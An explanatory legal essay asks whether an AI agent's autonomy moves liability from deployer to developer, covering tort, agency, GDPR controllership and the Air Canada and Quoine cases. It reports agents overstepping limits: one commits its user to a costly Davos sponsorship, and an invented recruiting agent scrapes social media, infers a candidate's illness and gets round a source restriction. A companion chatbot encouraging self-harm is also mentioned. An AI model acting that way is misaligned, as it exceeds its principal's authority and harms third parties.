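# Does an AI agent's autonomy shift legal responsibility from the company that deploys it to the company that built it?

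## The parties, and the argument that autonomy moves responsibility

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that pursues a goal by planning steps, using tools such as a web browser or a payment system, and acting without a person approving each step. Companies use AI agents to write code, book travel, screen job applicants and negotiate with suppliers. When an agent causes harm, nobody can sue the agent itself, because an AI system has no legal personality. Responsibility has to fall on the people and companies that develop, deploy or use it.

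Much of the law assigns responsibility to whoever was in control. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) states the ordinary rule: "Those who have control can be held responsible for what they control." That rule is harder to apply to an AI agent because the agent makes choices that a person used to make. Some lawyers and policy researchers conclude that responsibility should shift from the company that deploys an AI agent to the company that built it, and that more of it should shift as the agent does more by itself.

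### Who stands around an AI agent

A single AI agent can involve five parties. The model developer trains the underlying AI model. The agent builder turns that model into a working product by adding instructions, tools, memory and an interface. The deployer is the organisation that puts the product to work for its own purposes, such as a bank or a retailer. The user gives it a task, and is often the deployer's employee or customer. The injured third party suffers the harm, perhaps without knowing that an AI agent had any part in it. One company may hold several of these positions, and "developer" covers both the model developer and the agent builder. (The vocabulary is not settled. Reed and colleagues use "deployer" for a company in the middle that adapts the model, and call the business at the end of the chain the "user".)

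Reed and colleagues describe knowledge as divided among the companies that build, adapt and use an AI system. Model developers know their models' limits and usual failures but not what customers will do with them. The companies in the middle adapt the model to the setting where harm occurs, and are often smaller and less technically able. The business that uses the system understands its own work best but may not know about flaws that others found earlier and kept confidential. Some risks come from interactions between components and appear only once the system is running.

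An AI agent given a goal can decide for itself whom to approach, what to propose and what price to accept. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) describes a case from a *New York Times* report of March 2026. Sebastian Heyneman asked an AI agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, it contacted people connected to the event, negotiated with a Swiss businessman and accepted a corporate sponsorship deal that cost 24,000 Swiss francs, or roughly $31,000. Heyneman said he could not pay, the organisers threatened to bar him, and he ended up paying nearly 4,000 euros to attend.

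### Degrees of autonomy

An AI agent is more autonomous the more such choices it makes without a human deciding or approving them. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define five levels of autonomy by the role left to the user. They illustrate every level with the same request, for a report on the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022, and keep the model, tools and computer the same.

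| Level | User's role | Who finds and picks the sources | Control the user keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user, with suggested searches and summaries on request | The whole workflow |
| 2 | Collaborator | Both, under a plan the user can edit | Taking over any task at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | The AI agent, which runs its references past the user | Pausing the work and asking for changes |
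| 4 | Approver | The AI agent, which stops only for logins, keys and sign-offs | Approving or refusing at those points |
| 5 | Observer | The AI agent alone | An activity log and an emergency off-switch |

Somewhere between levels 3 and 4, the choice of sources passes from people to the agent. This matters in data protection law, which places the main duties on whoever decides why and how to process personal data.

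Autonomy is separate from capability, which is how well the AI agent performs. Feng and colleagues point out that a very capable system has little autonomy if it must consult its user before every action, while a system that can only call a calculator has a lot if it runs all day unsupervised. So a better model does not by itself make an agent more autonomous. The agent builder decides what approval steps exist, and the deployer often decides which of them to switch on. Feng and colleagues treat the level of autonomy as the developer's design decision, which is only partly right even on their own example, since at level 4 of their scale the user lists in advance the actions that need approval.

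The official level can also overstate how much oversight humans provide. Feng and colleagues worry about approvers who stop reading what they approve. An AI agent at level 4 with an inattentive approver behaves much like one at level 5. A court would have to decide on the facts whether that inattention is the deployer's fault or a foreseeable result of the design.

### The argument in three premises

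The most direct case for moving responsibility is *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), a policy brief that the European think tank Interface published with the Ada Lovelace Institute. It starts from Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, under which the person in charge of a car is not criminally liable for how it drives in self-driving mode, and the manufacturer or software developer is responsible instead. Interface proposes a similar scale for AI agents, with its own five levels. At levels 1 and 2, liability stays largely with the user, which here includes the deployer. At levels 3 and 4, it begins to pass to developers and integrators, and at level 5, developers and providers bear most of it.

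Taken apart, the argument has three premises:

1. Responsibility follows control.
2. Autonomy reduces the deployer's control.
3. The control that is left lies with the developer.

In much of tort law, the law of compensation for wrongs outside contract, responsibility follows control. Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Fluid Agency in AI Systems*, find that the existing rules for AI rest on the user's control over what the system produces and the developer's ability to foresee its uses and harms. Where either is present, courts can hold someone responsible. A person who has a chatbot draft a contract, checks it and signs it will probably be responsible for the errors. The maker of a narrow diagnostic tool can foresee how doctors will use it. But control is only one of the two foundations, and several legal rules don't require it. An employer is liable for an employee's careless driving on the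 job. A hospital may owe its patients a duty that it cannot delegate. Where a rule of that sort applies, the deployer cannot avoid liability by showing that it lacked control.

Autonomy reduces the deployer's control over an AI agent's individual choices, but much less obviously over everything else, because the deployer still sets the goal, supplies the passwords, decides what the agent may access and can usually stop it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) concludes that a deployer with the power to configure, constrain and terminate an AI agent probably still has control of it. Yao, who is otherwise willing to shift liability to developers, treats a user's informed decision to switch on an autonomous mode as a reason to increase that user's share of the fault. The self-driving car is a poor guide because a passenger does not rewrite the car's instructions or give it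 access to a customer database. The British scheme also rests on legislation, supported by certification before use and compulsory insurance, so it shows that Parliament can move responsibility but leaves open whether a court would do so without legislation.

The weakest premise is that the remaining control lies with the developer, since perhaps nobody has it. Mukherjee and Chang argue that AI agents undermine both the user's control and the developer's ability to foresee what the system will do. Opaque systems give users an illusion of control, long exchanges between user and software make it hard to tell which of them caused a result, and a system sold for drafting contracts may end up doing financial forecasting. They fear a "responsibility gap", the philosopher Andreas Matthias's term for harm where no party meets the legal requirements for being held responsible. They also fear the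 opposite mistake, which Madeleine Elish calls the "moral crumple zone", where the nearest human is blamed despite having had little practical control.

Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, doubts that the problem is so new. In his view, AI agents resemble ordinary products in most respects, and courts have long dealt with uncertain causes, such as when a patient might have died even with good treatment. He thinks targeted refinements to tort law would be enough. Much depends on how precisely a developer must foresee the harm. Nobody could have predicted a sponsorship deal in Davos, but it is easy to predict that an AI agent with the power to negotiate might agree to something its user cannot afford. English lawyers seem to accept that general kind of foresight as sufficient. Lavy, Munden and colleagues addressed unintended harm in *Liability for AI harms under the private law of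 England and Wales*, a non-binding statement of July 2026. They wrote it for the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a panel of lawyers and academics under a senior judge. According to Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems*, the taskforce thinks liability for autonomous acts is highly likely "unless acts of the kind in question were unforeseeable". But as Yao points out, general foresight can show that a developer owed some duty of care without showing how to divide the fault between developer and user.

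"The developer" also covers two parties, the company that builds the agent and the company that builds the underlying model. Whittaker, in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?*, a summary by a member of the taskforce's expert group, reports that the developer of a narrowly targeted application is likely to be liable for foreseeable harm, whereas the developer of a general-purpose model mostly will not be liable for unforeseeable or insufficiently tested uses. So responsibility that shifts away from the deployer may reach only the agent builder. Some faults do belong with the model developer. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of a model that reproduces sensitive training data, which its developer can fix more reliably than every company that builds on it.

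### Four kinds of control

Part of the argument's appeal comes from the word "control", which lawyers use for at least four different things.

One kind of control is making the particular choice, which an AI agent's autonomy by definition takes away from the deployer. Heyneman did not choose the sponsorship, just as a deployer whose agent selects its own sources does not choose those sources.

Another kind of control is the right to direct, on which the law of agency depends. Under that law, a legal agent is a person or company that acts on behalf of a principal and subject to the principal's control, and the agent's authorised acts bind the principal. Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, quotes the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of US law, which treats this control as incomplete because "no agent is an automaton who mindlessly but perfectly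 executes commands." A principal who lets a human negotiator use judgement keeps the right to direct the negotiation. An AI agent cannot be a legal agent, since the Restatement requires both principal and agent to be persons, but the comparison weakens the idea that giving an agent discretion means giving up control.

Yao instead compares a user who sets a goal and leaves the steps to software with a client who hires an independent contractor. A client who specifies only the result and leaves the methods to the contractor is generally not liable for the contractor's wrongs. Yao describes the test as how much control the principal *exercises* over the work, while Mukherjee and Chang describe the employer's liability as depending on the *right* to control it. The difference matters when a deployer could have dictated the AI agent's methods but chose not to, because it exercised little control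 but kept the full right to do so.

The third kind of control is over the AI agent's design, which determines what it can do at all. This includes its training, its tools, its spending caps and the points at which it must ask permission. The model developer and the agent builder have most of this control. The deployer also has some whenever it writes the standing instructions or connects the AI agent to its own systems.

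The last factor is the ability to prevent the harm, which depends on who could have stepped in, with what information and in how much time. The taskforce considers this when a criminal misuses an AI system. Pinsent Masons report that a developer or deployer is unlikely to be liable for that misuse unless the system was obviously dangerous or the company had the power to prevent the misuse and should have used that power.

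A deployer can hand some choices to an AI agent and still control others. Suppose a recruitment firm sets an AI agent at level 4 to research candidates. The firm no longer picks the websites, but it can still forbid some of them, require approval before the agent contacts anyone, read the log and end the project. At level 5, the firm may keep a contractual right to direct the work, but in practice it can only switch the agent off, which won't prevent a harm that happens within seconds when nobody is watching. Beyond that, the firm controls only the decision to deploy the agent in the first place. The agent's design may also hide the problem from the deployer. Mukherjee and Chang's companion article, *Operational Agency* (2026), argues that when a developer's architecture prevents the user from seeing what the agent's helper programs are doing, the user's failure to intervene does not break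 the chain of responsibility back to the developer. That seems right, and the case for holding the developer responsible is strongest in this situation.

### The legal terms

Negligence is liability for harm caused by a failure to take reasonable care. The injured person usually has to prove the carelessness, the harm and the link between them, and the harm must be of a foreseeable type. Strict liability requires no proof of carelessness. Product liability, which is often strict, makes a maker or seller liable for harm that a defective product causes. The Institute for Law & AI's *Insuring emerging risks* (2025) describes American product liability as covering defects in design, manufacture and the information supplied with the product. English law limits strict product liability to tangible goods, which excludes most AI sold purely as software. Vicarious liability makes one party, even if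 it is not at fault, liable for another's wrong because of their relationship, most often that of employer and employee. Whittaker notes that in English law nobody can be vicariously liable for an AI system itself, because it is not a person who can commit a wrong.

Three further rules govern cases with several wrongdoers. In a hypothetical case, an AI agent causes a customer to lose $100,000, and the court finds the deployer 60 per cent at fault, the agent builder 30 per cent and the customer, who ignored a warning, 10 per cent. Comparative fault, which English lawyers call contributory negligence when it concerns the injured person's own share, reduces her award to $90,000. Under joint and several liability, she may collect the whole $90,000 from either company. If she collects it from the agent builder, the rule of contribution allows the builder to claim $60,000 from the deployer. If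 the deployer is bankrupt, the builder bears that loss. Where liability is several only, the customer must collect $60,000 from the deployer and $30,000 from the builder, so she bears the loss if the deployer is bankrupt.

### Adding a party without releasing one

The example shows that a second party can become responsible while the first remains responsible. Bringing in the agent builder may reduce what the deployer pays in the end, because the shares of fault must add up to 100 per cent. Under joint and several liability, however, the customer can still collect the full amount from the deployer.

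Much of the writing that seems to support shifting responsibility to developers actually supports making them responsible alongside deployers. The taskforce says that "a developer and/or deployer" is likely to answer for autonomous acts, and its discussion of duties that an organisation cannot delegate also supports adding responsibility rather than moving it. According to Mills & Reeve's *FutureProof* (2026), an NHS trust, which runs hospitals in England, cannot escape liability for a defective diagnostic tool by pointing to the developer's fault, but it may seek a contribution from that developer. Reed and colleagues want regulators' powers to extend to developers and integrators while the regulated business remains primarily responsible. Despite their doubts about existing law, Mukherjee and Chang would impose strict liability on developers in high-risk fields and also expand the liability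 of the organisations that deploy the systems.

Yao proposes a true shift, but only for a limited class of cases. If the log of the AI agent's steps links the user's goal to the harmful act, the user may still be partly liable, depending on what he controlled or approved. If the agent pursued an aim nobody gave it, Yao compares it to an employee who abandons the job for a private errand. The user's liability then "detaches", and the developer is strictly liable for a design that allowed the departure. Yao's main example is a companion chatbot that drifts into encouraging a vulnerable user to harm himself. The user is the victim in that case, and the analysis includes no separate deployer whose own care is in question. A business that used an AI agent to handle other people's affairs would also be responsible for how carefully it chose, configured and monitored the agent, just as an employer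 who hires carelessly is not excused because the employee was on a private errand.

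## An AI agent that picks its own data sources: data protection roles

Data protection law is a good test of the argument because it ties responsibility to deciding why and how personal data is processed, and an AI agent can take over much of the "how". In an invented example, an employer buys an AI recruiting agent and gives it one instruction, to find five good candidates for a warehouse manager job. The employer expects it to search job boards, but it also searches social media, reads the public posts of several hundred people who never applied, and draws conclusions about them. The agent infers from one woman's posts about her hospital visits that she has a chronic illness, stores the inference in its memory and leaves her off the list. The employer sees only the five names.

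The agent builder, an outside company, sells the product as an online service and runs it on its own servers, using a model rented from a model developer. The product has a setting that can limit searches to approved websites, but the employer left it at the default, which allows searches of the open web. The woman may also have a discrimination claim, perhaps even against the software's developer, but the issue here is who is responsible for the use of her data.

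### What makes a company a controller

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which UK law largely copies, places most duties on the controller. A controller must have a lawful ground for using personal data, tell people about that use and collect no more than it needs. Article 4(7) defines the controller as the person or body that, "alone or jointly with others", determines the purposes and means of the processing. Those who do so together are joint controllers. A processor handles the data on a controller's behalf. Only a person, a company or another body can hold any of these roles, so the recruiting agent cannot be the controller of its own search, and its choices must be attributed to someone who can hold a role.

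A company that hires another to handle data rarely dictates every detail. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national regulators, distinguishes between essential and non-essential means of processing in its *Guidelines 07/2020 on the concepts of controller and processor in the GDPR* (2021). Essential means are closely linked to the purpose and scope of the processing: which data are processed, whose data they are, how long they are kept, and who may see them. Only a controller may decide these. A processor may decide non-essential means, such as the software or the details of security. A payroll company remains a processor when it picks its own software, as long as the employer tells it whom to pay, how much, and how long to keep the records.

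The EDPB's list of essential means gives only examples, and data sources are not among them. They still seem essential, because choosing a source largely determines which data is collected and whose. A job board yields CVs from people who want a job, while social media yields holiday photographs, political opinions and remarks about hospitals from people who may not want a new one.

It is harder to say who picked the data source. The EDPB's examples support different answers, depending on whether the AI agent is more like the employer's staff or an outside firm. When a marketing department decides for itself which customers to target and with what data, the company is the controller, not the department, because the staff are acting within the company's business. But an accounting firm that decides for itself which records it needs for an audit is a controller. So the employer has all the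 responsibility if the recruiting agent resembles its staff, while the agent builder becomes a controller if the agent resembles an outside firm. However, the accounting firm is a controller because people there decide what to collect, and nobody at the agent builder decided to read this woman's posts.

If a processor breaches the GDPR by determining the purposes and means of processing, Article 28(10) treats it as the controller of that processing. In the EDPB's example, an advertising company receives a client's customer database for a campaign and then uses it to develop its own business. The rule fits that case better than one in which software strays from its instructions while pursuing the customer's goal, because the wording refers to purposes *and* means, and the software has changed only the means.

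Under Article 82, anyone who suffers damage from a breach of the GDPR, including distress, can claim compensation from a controller involved in the processing. A processor is liable only if it broke a duty that the GDPR places on processors, or if it acted outside or against the controller's lawful instructions. Either is exempt if it proves that it was not in any way responsible for the event that caused the damage. Where several companies are responsible for damage from the same processing, they are jointly and severally liable, so the woman could claim the full amount from the agent builder if it counts as one of them.

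### Four rulings on factual influence

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) identifies a controller by its actual influence and does not treat contracts or job titles as decisive. Three of the court's four main rulings were made under the GDPR's predecessor, a 1995 directive, but the EDPB considers them still valid because the definition of a controller has not changed.

*Wirtschaftsakademie* concerned a German education company with a page on Facebook. Facebook collected data about the page's visitors and supplied the company with statistics. The CJEU held the two jointly responsible (*The administrator of a fan page on Facebook is jointly responsible*, 2018), even though the company had no access to the visitors' data. According to the EDPB, this was because the company had set parameters to suit its target audience and each side had its own interest, Facebook in improving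 its advertising and the company in learning how to promote itself.

The *Jehovah's Witnesses* case, decided a month later, concerned notes that members made while preaching door to door. The religious community had given no written instructions about the notes and did not need access to them. But it had organised the preaching and knew in general terms that members were processing data. The CJEU held that anyone who influences processing for its own purposes, and so takes part in determining the purposes and means, can be a controller. According to the EU Fundamental Rights Agency's summary, *CJEU Case C-25/17 / Opinion*, the Advocate General, who advises the court, had suggested asking whether the community was "in a position to exert influence de facto".

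In *Fashion ID*, an online clothes shop had put Facebook's "Like" button on its website, and the button sent visitors' data to Facebook. The CJEU's *The operator of a website that features a Facebook ‘Like’ button* (2019) reports that the shop could be a joint controller of the collection and transmission but not, in principle, of what Facebook alone did with the data afterwards. A company can therefore be a controller for one step of the processing but not for the next.

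The closest case to the recruiting agent is C-683/21, the CJEU's *Nacionalinis visuomenės sveikatos centras* (2023). In March 2020 Lithuania's health minister told the National Public Health Centre to acquire an IT system for tracking people exposed to COVID-19. A company called ITSS built an app, and the centre's staff emailed the company about the wording of the questions. The app went into Google's and Apple's stores in April, and 3,802 people used it. The centre never signed a contract, acquired the app or authorised its release. The Lithuanian regulator fined the centre €12,000 and ITSS €3,000 as joint controllers. The centre said that ITSS was the only controller, and ITSS said that it was a processor following the centre's instructions.

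The court held that the centre could be a controller on these facts, even though it had processed no data itself. It had commissioned the app for its own objective, expected it to process users' data and helped decide which questions it included. An express objection by the centre before the release would have mattered, and the court left the Lithuanian judges to determine whether it had made one. Joint controllers also don't need an agreement with each other. Separate decisions are enough if they complement each other and each has "a tangible impact" on the purposes and means of the processing.

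These rulings leave the employer in a weak position to deny that it is a controller. It set the goal for its own benefit, expected the recruiting agent to process personal data, chose the tool, and never objected to anything. The rulings give less guidance on the agent's builder. Facebook wanted to improve its advertising business, whereas ITSS, as the Lithuanian court described it, wanted only its fee, and the CJEU did not rule on whether that made ITSS a processor.

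### Spain's answer and Britain's

Spain's regulator, the Agencia Española de Protección de Datos (AEPD), treats an AI agent's level of autonomy as a choice for the employer, as controller. The AEPD's *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026) describes autonomy as including the freedom to decide which internal or external sources to consult, and calls the level of autonomy "a design decision of the controller". The guidance cites the scale of Feng and colleagues here, although they treat the level as the developer's decision. The controller must set the degree of autonomy for each use of data, justify it with evidence and document it. An outside company that provides the whole AI agent as a service is a processor.

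The AEPD reaches this result by asking what the parties' relationship would be without the AI agent. If an agent takes over a company's travel arrangements from a clerk and queries the same services she did, the company is processing the same data as before. How much data the clerk or the agent collects depends on how the company designs the task and what instructions it gives.

The AEPD warns that without strict control over an AI agent's sources, tools and memory, nobody can anticipate what the system will do. It attributes this to poor implementation, which the controller can correct. Its remedies include a catalogue of approved services, limits on the services available for each task, and human approval when an AI agent tries to enter a database outside its usual scope. On this view, the employer that left open web access switched on made a decision about sources, even if it didn't realise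 it.

The UK's regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), had a different concern, which was that the company using an AI system may know too little to decide anything. In August 2024 the ICO's *Generative AI fifth call for evidence* listed the "overarching decisions" that make someone a controller. They include which types and categories of data to use and which sources to take them from, such as specific social media platforms. Processors may make day-to-day decisions but not these. The ICO was especially concerned about closed-access models, which customers can use but cannot inspect or fundamentally change. The developer of such a model has already chosen its training data, design and safeguards, and so has partly determined how the model will handle data later. The ICO thought the developer and the customer were likely to be joint controllers in these cases. It also suspected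 that many companies had called themselves controller and processor when they were joint controllers.

The consultation's closest example to the recruiting agent involves human consultants, who analyse the queries that people type into a client's app. Their consultancy could be a joint controller if the client's instructions are high-level and it therefore "uses a lot of its own judgement". The recruiting agent's instruction, "Find five good candidates", is also very high-level.

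Only 16 responses came in. Developers accepted that they were controllers while building their models, but argued that they had too little influence to be controllers once customers were using them. One trade body feared that the stronger party would push its obligations on to the weaker one. A technology company said that joint controllership caused confusion and that clear contracts would work better. In December 2024 the ICO's *Allocating controllership across the generative AI supply chain* kept the original position, but added that joint controllership is more likely where both parties retain shared objectives or influence during deployment. It also said that joint controllers need not share everything equally, and that contracts do not override the facts.

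The ICO has since moved closer to the AEPD in tone. The ICO's *Data protection and privacy risks*, a chapter of its January 2026 report on agentic AI, says that organisations remain responsible for the personal information their AI agents use. It accepts that developers and deployers do not fully control systems with more agency, but says they "retain control over whether to deploy those systems or not", and over how much risk they accept. The ICO foresees AI agents that seek out new personal information without the person's knowledge, and regards the controller's obligations as unchanged. Still, it wants suppliers to ensure that their products suit their customers, and it calls for identifying "one or more data controllers", which leaves room for joint control. The chapter is mainly about future risks. The ICO has promised a code of practice on AI and automated decisions that will set out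 what it expects of companies.

### Sources the employer never sees

The Spanish view works only if an employer can decide on sources it never sees, and to a large extent it can. The Jehovah's Witnesses community did not have to read its members' notes to be a controller. In one of the EDPB's examples, a company orders market research and receives only statistics, but it is the controller because it wanted the research and specified what to ask. In another, a customer uses a cloud storage service on take-it-or-leave-it terms. The customer could change nothing about the service, but it is the controller of what it stores there because it decided to use the service, and choosing a tool counts as taking part in choosing the means.

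But the people in these examples knew roughly what data the others would handle. The research client supplied the questions, as the Lithuanian health centre did in part. The EDPB also expects a processor to describe its service to the customer in detail, and the customer to actively approve it. If the agent builder's description reads "searches the open web, including social media", an employer that goes ahead has decided to allow social media. If it reads "finds the best candidates using AI", the employer has decided little beyond the goal, and the EDPB is firm that a controller must decide more than that.

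This does not excuse an employer that bought on the vaguer description. A controller that collects data from other sources must inform the people concerned within a reasonable time. An employer that doesn't know whose profiles its AI agent has read cannot do that, or check whether it had a lawful ground for reading them. Its ignorance is a breach of its duties, so it can hardly be a defence. Otherwise an employer could reduce its responsibility by asking fewer questions about the product. The EDPB advises controllers to consider whether a provider allows them enough control before they entrust data to it, so an employer that would not have enough control should not buy the product.

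A source that no sensible description would have covered is a harder case. Suppose the recruiting agent finds a leaked file of hospital records and reads that too. The employer set the purpose and allowed a web search, but it is a stretch to say that it determined the use of these records. The CJEU's 2023 ruling offers the employer a defence, at least against fines. A regulator cannot fine a controller for its processor's conduct if "it cannot reasonably be considered that that controller consented" to it. Reading leaked hospital records would probably meet that test, but reading public social media posts would not, because many human recruiters look candidates up online.

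### A search the developer never hears of

The British view has the opposite difficulty, because it seems odd to say that the agent builder decided anything about a search if nobody there knows it took place. The builder's role depends partly on where the software runs. If the employer had installed the whole product on its own computers, the builder would have received no personal data. The ICO accepts that a developer that only makes a product for others to use may have no role in the processing. The GDPR regulates the processing of data and leaves the manufacture of software mostly alone, so a developer can reduce its exposure by taking no part in the processing its product carries out. In the invented case, however, the search runs on the agent builder's servers. The builder is therefore at least a processor, because it collects and stores the woman's data even if none of its employees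 ever looks at it.

To be a joint controller, the agent builder must also help determine both the purposes and the means, because the CJEU requires each joint controller to meet the full definition of a controller independently. The ICO has a good argument that the builder helps determine the means. The builder chose the search tools, wrote the standing instructions, made the open web the default and decided what the memory would keep. These choices preceded the search and shaped it, much as the health centre's questions shaped answers that it never collected. In *Comments on EDPB Guidelines 07/2020*, McAuley, Edwards and colleagues (2020) asked the EDPB to say more about this kind of influence, especially where the provider has much more power than its customer. The final guidelines still treat a cloud company that offers its service on a take-it-or-leave-it basis as a processor, so long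 as it stores the data only for its customers.

The argument is weaker on purposes. The employer wants to hire a warehouse manager, and the agent builder wants its fee. The EDPB considers a company a processor if it earns money from a service but has no purpose of its own for the data. The ICO relies on "shared objectives", but it is hard to see what objective an agent builder shares with each customer beyond a product that works. Most of what the ICO wrote about choosing data also concerned training data, which developers do select. Searching for candidates only when an employer asks is a different kind of choice, and the consultation included no worked example of it.

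The answer would change if the agent builder kept a pool of candidate profiles from all its customers and used it to improve everyone's matches. The builder would then be in much the same position as the recruitment company in one of the EDPB's examples. That company looks for candidates both among the CVs an employer has received and in its own database, which makes its matching service better and more profitable. The recruitment company and the employer are joint controllers of the matching, while the recruitment company alone controls its database and the employer alone controls the interviews and hiring.

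The two regulators seem to have different products in mind. The AEPD describes a deployer that can adjust the agent's settings, while the ICO describes one that cannot see or change how the agent works. A builder that offers a list of permitted sources and a readable log is probably a processor. One that hides the sources and benefits from the data is probably a joint controller. The regulators are most likely to disagree about a builder that hides the sources but does not benefit from the data, and there the EDPB's guidelines favour the AEPD's answer. The employer is a controller on either view.

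### Roles at each step

Setting the goal and choosing the sources are decisions about processing, while the other steps are the processing itself. The table is based on the original facts, in which the agent builder hosts the product, disclosed that it searches the open web, and gave the employer a way to restrict it.

| Step | Employer | Agent builder | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal: find five candidates | Controller | No role | The employer alone decides why anyone should process the data |
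| Choice of sources | Controller | Processor; joint controller if it hid the sources and had its own purpose for the data | The employer knew of the open-web default and could have changed it |
| Collection of social media posts | Controller | Processor | The builder's servers gather the posts for the employer's purpose |
| Inference of the illness | Controller | Processor, with the model developer as its sub-processor | Assessing candidates is the service that the employer bought |
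| Memory | Controller | Processor if it keeps each customer's memory separate; joint controller if it pools them to improve matching for all | Pooling gives the builder a purpose of its own |
| Reuse for training | Controller of the handover, if it agreed to one | Controller | The builder wants a better product |

The social media company is a controller of the data on its own platform. When an AI agent retrieves personal data from such a service, the AEPD would normally treat this as a disclosure from one controller to another. Public posts are still personal data, so the employer needs its own lawful ground to collect them.

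The inference creates new personal data about health, one of the "special categories" that the GDPR protects most strictly and that nobody may process without a specific exception. The employer never asked about anyone's health, but the ICO warns that an AI agent may infer and use such data even when its task has nothing to do with them, and it expects organisations to assess that possibility in advance. They can also restrict the system's ability to make such inferences. An employer that did neither would struggle to argue that it could not have foreseen the inference.

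The agent builder's design choices matter most for memory, because the EDPB treats the storage period as an essential means of processing. If the product keeps inferences for a year by default, the employer has to know that and approve it. The AEPD wants controllers to ask whether an AI agent needs to remember particular people at all to do later tasks well. Otherwise, the agent might bring up the woman's supposed illness again the next time the employer has a vacancy, with no record of where the information came from. The AEPD also points out that when one model serves several purposes, its logs can gather personal data from all of them. The risk is greater when an outside company runs the model.

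Reuse for training is the clearest example of responsibility that falls on the developer. This doesn't depend on the agent's autonomy, since the agent builder would be a controller even if it trained on data that employees had typed in by hand. The ICO rejected some respondents' argument that a developer could remain a processor when it improves its model with a customer's data because the customer benefits too. It reasoned that the developer is still pursuing its own purposes. If the employer never agreed to the reuse, the agent builder has gone beyond its instructions and Article 28(10) clearly applies. If the employer did agree, it shares the data as one controller with another, and each must be able to justify its own part.

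### When the AI agent ignores a limit

Now suppose the employer had used the setting to approve only two job boards, but the recruiting agent still reached social media through a search tool that the setting failed to block. The employer would have a good defence against a fine. The CJEU allows fines only for intentional or negligent infringements, and a controller is not responsible for a processor that handles data "in a manner incompatible with the framework" the controller laid down. An employer that had set no limit could not use this defence, because there would be no framework for the search to breach.

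Article 28(10) again fits the agent builder poorly, because nobody there adopted a new purpose or chose social media. But the woman doesn't need to show that the builder became a controller. Its servers processed her data outside the employer's instructions, which is enough to make a processor liable under Article 82. The responsibility gap that Mukherjee and Chang fear, where no party meets the legal requirements, is narrower in data protection than elsewhere because a processor must stay within its instructions whether or not anyone there meant to depart from them.

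Suppose a court values her damage at €10,000, and consider three versions of the case in which the recruiting agent is equally autonomous. In the original version, the employer left the open web on and the agent builder followed the employer's instructions and met its own duties, so she can recover the €10,000 only from the employer. If the employer had approved only the job boards but then ignored weeks of logs showing visits to social media, it could not prove that it was in no way responsible. She could then claim the full amount from either company and leave them to divide it. If the employer had instead tested the limit, read the logs and found nothing wrong, it would have a real chance of avoiding liability, which would leave the agent builder to pay.

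## Air Canada's chatbot and Quoine's trading program: statements and contracts made by software

Responsibility in data protection law depends on who decided how to use personal data, but when software misinforms a customer or places an order, it depends more on whose statement or order the other side was entitled to rely on. In two leading decisions, that was the company using the software. One involved a chatbot that misled an airline passenger, and the other a trading program that sold cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market price. A court would probably start from these decisions if an AI agent made a false statement or a bad bargain, although neither program worked towards a goal by itself as an AI agent does, and neither decision rested on the law of agency.

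### An airline's chatbot

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022, and the same day Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. According to the website's chatbot, passengers who had already travelled could claim the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. This was wrong, and the chatbot's answer linked to a page where the airline explained that it did not give the discount after travel. Moffatt bought tickets there and back for about C$1,630, applied for the discount within a week, and spent the next few months trying to get a refund.

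In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, the airline argued, without explaining why, that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal said this amounted to claiming that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity" responsible for its own actions. That is the ruling's best-known line, but the airline may never have put it that way. The tribunal called the argument remarkable and rejected it. It reasoned that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website, that the airline was responsible for everything on the site, whether it came from a fixed page or a chatbot, and that customers had no reason to check one part of the site against another.

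The tribunal found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to show that the airline owed a duty of care, that the statement was misleading, that the airline made it carelessly, and that Moffatt reasonably relied on it and lost money. The tribunal awarded C$650.88 for the difference in fares, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

The ruling is weaker support for deployer liability than its fame suggests. In a message to a lawyers' mailing list titled *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, Hedley (2024) called it a low-level decision with a rather superficial analysis. The tribunal did not discuss what precautions a careful airline would take, and Air Canada gave it no information about how the chatbot worked. The only parties were the passenger and the airline, so the tribunal had no reason to consider the chatbot's developer. Under the tribunal's reasoning, an airline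 that had tested its chatbot thoroughly could not blame the chatbot, but it could still argue that it took reasonable care and that one false answer does not prove otherwise.

### Trades that no human saw

Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange in Singapore and placed most of the standing buy and sell orders there itself, using a program that copied prices from other exchanges. On 13 April 2017 Quoine changed some passwords and forgot to update the program, so it stopped placing orders. Over the next six days the standing orders ran low. Quoine's system then calculated that two customers who had borrowed ether, a cryptocurrency, might be unable to repay it, and automatically bought ether for them at the best price available.

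The best price available came from B2C2, a trading company whose program offered ether at a fallback price of 10 bitcoin each when it found too few orders to calculate a price. The market rate was about 0.04 bitcoin. B2C2 sold about 309 ether for 3,092 bitcoin in 13 trades, and would have received about 12 bitcoin at the market rate. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, although completed trades were "irreversible" under its own terms, and B2C2 sued.

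In *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), four of the five judges in the Singapore Court of Appeal held that the trades were valid contracts between B2C2 and the two customers, even though nobody had known the trades would happen or on what terms. They also held that Quoine had broken its own contract with B2C2 by cancelling the trades. The majority compared the trades to insurance policies in an English case, which bound the insurers even though shared software had issued them before the insurers knew about them. At trial, the Singapore International Commercial Court (2019) had similarly said that traders must have procedures to guard against the dangers of algorithmic trading.

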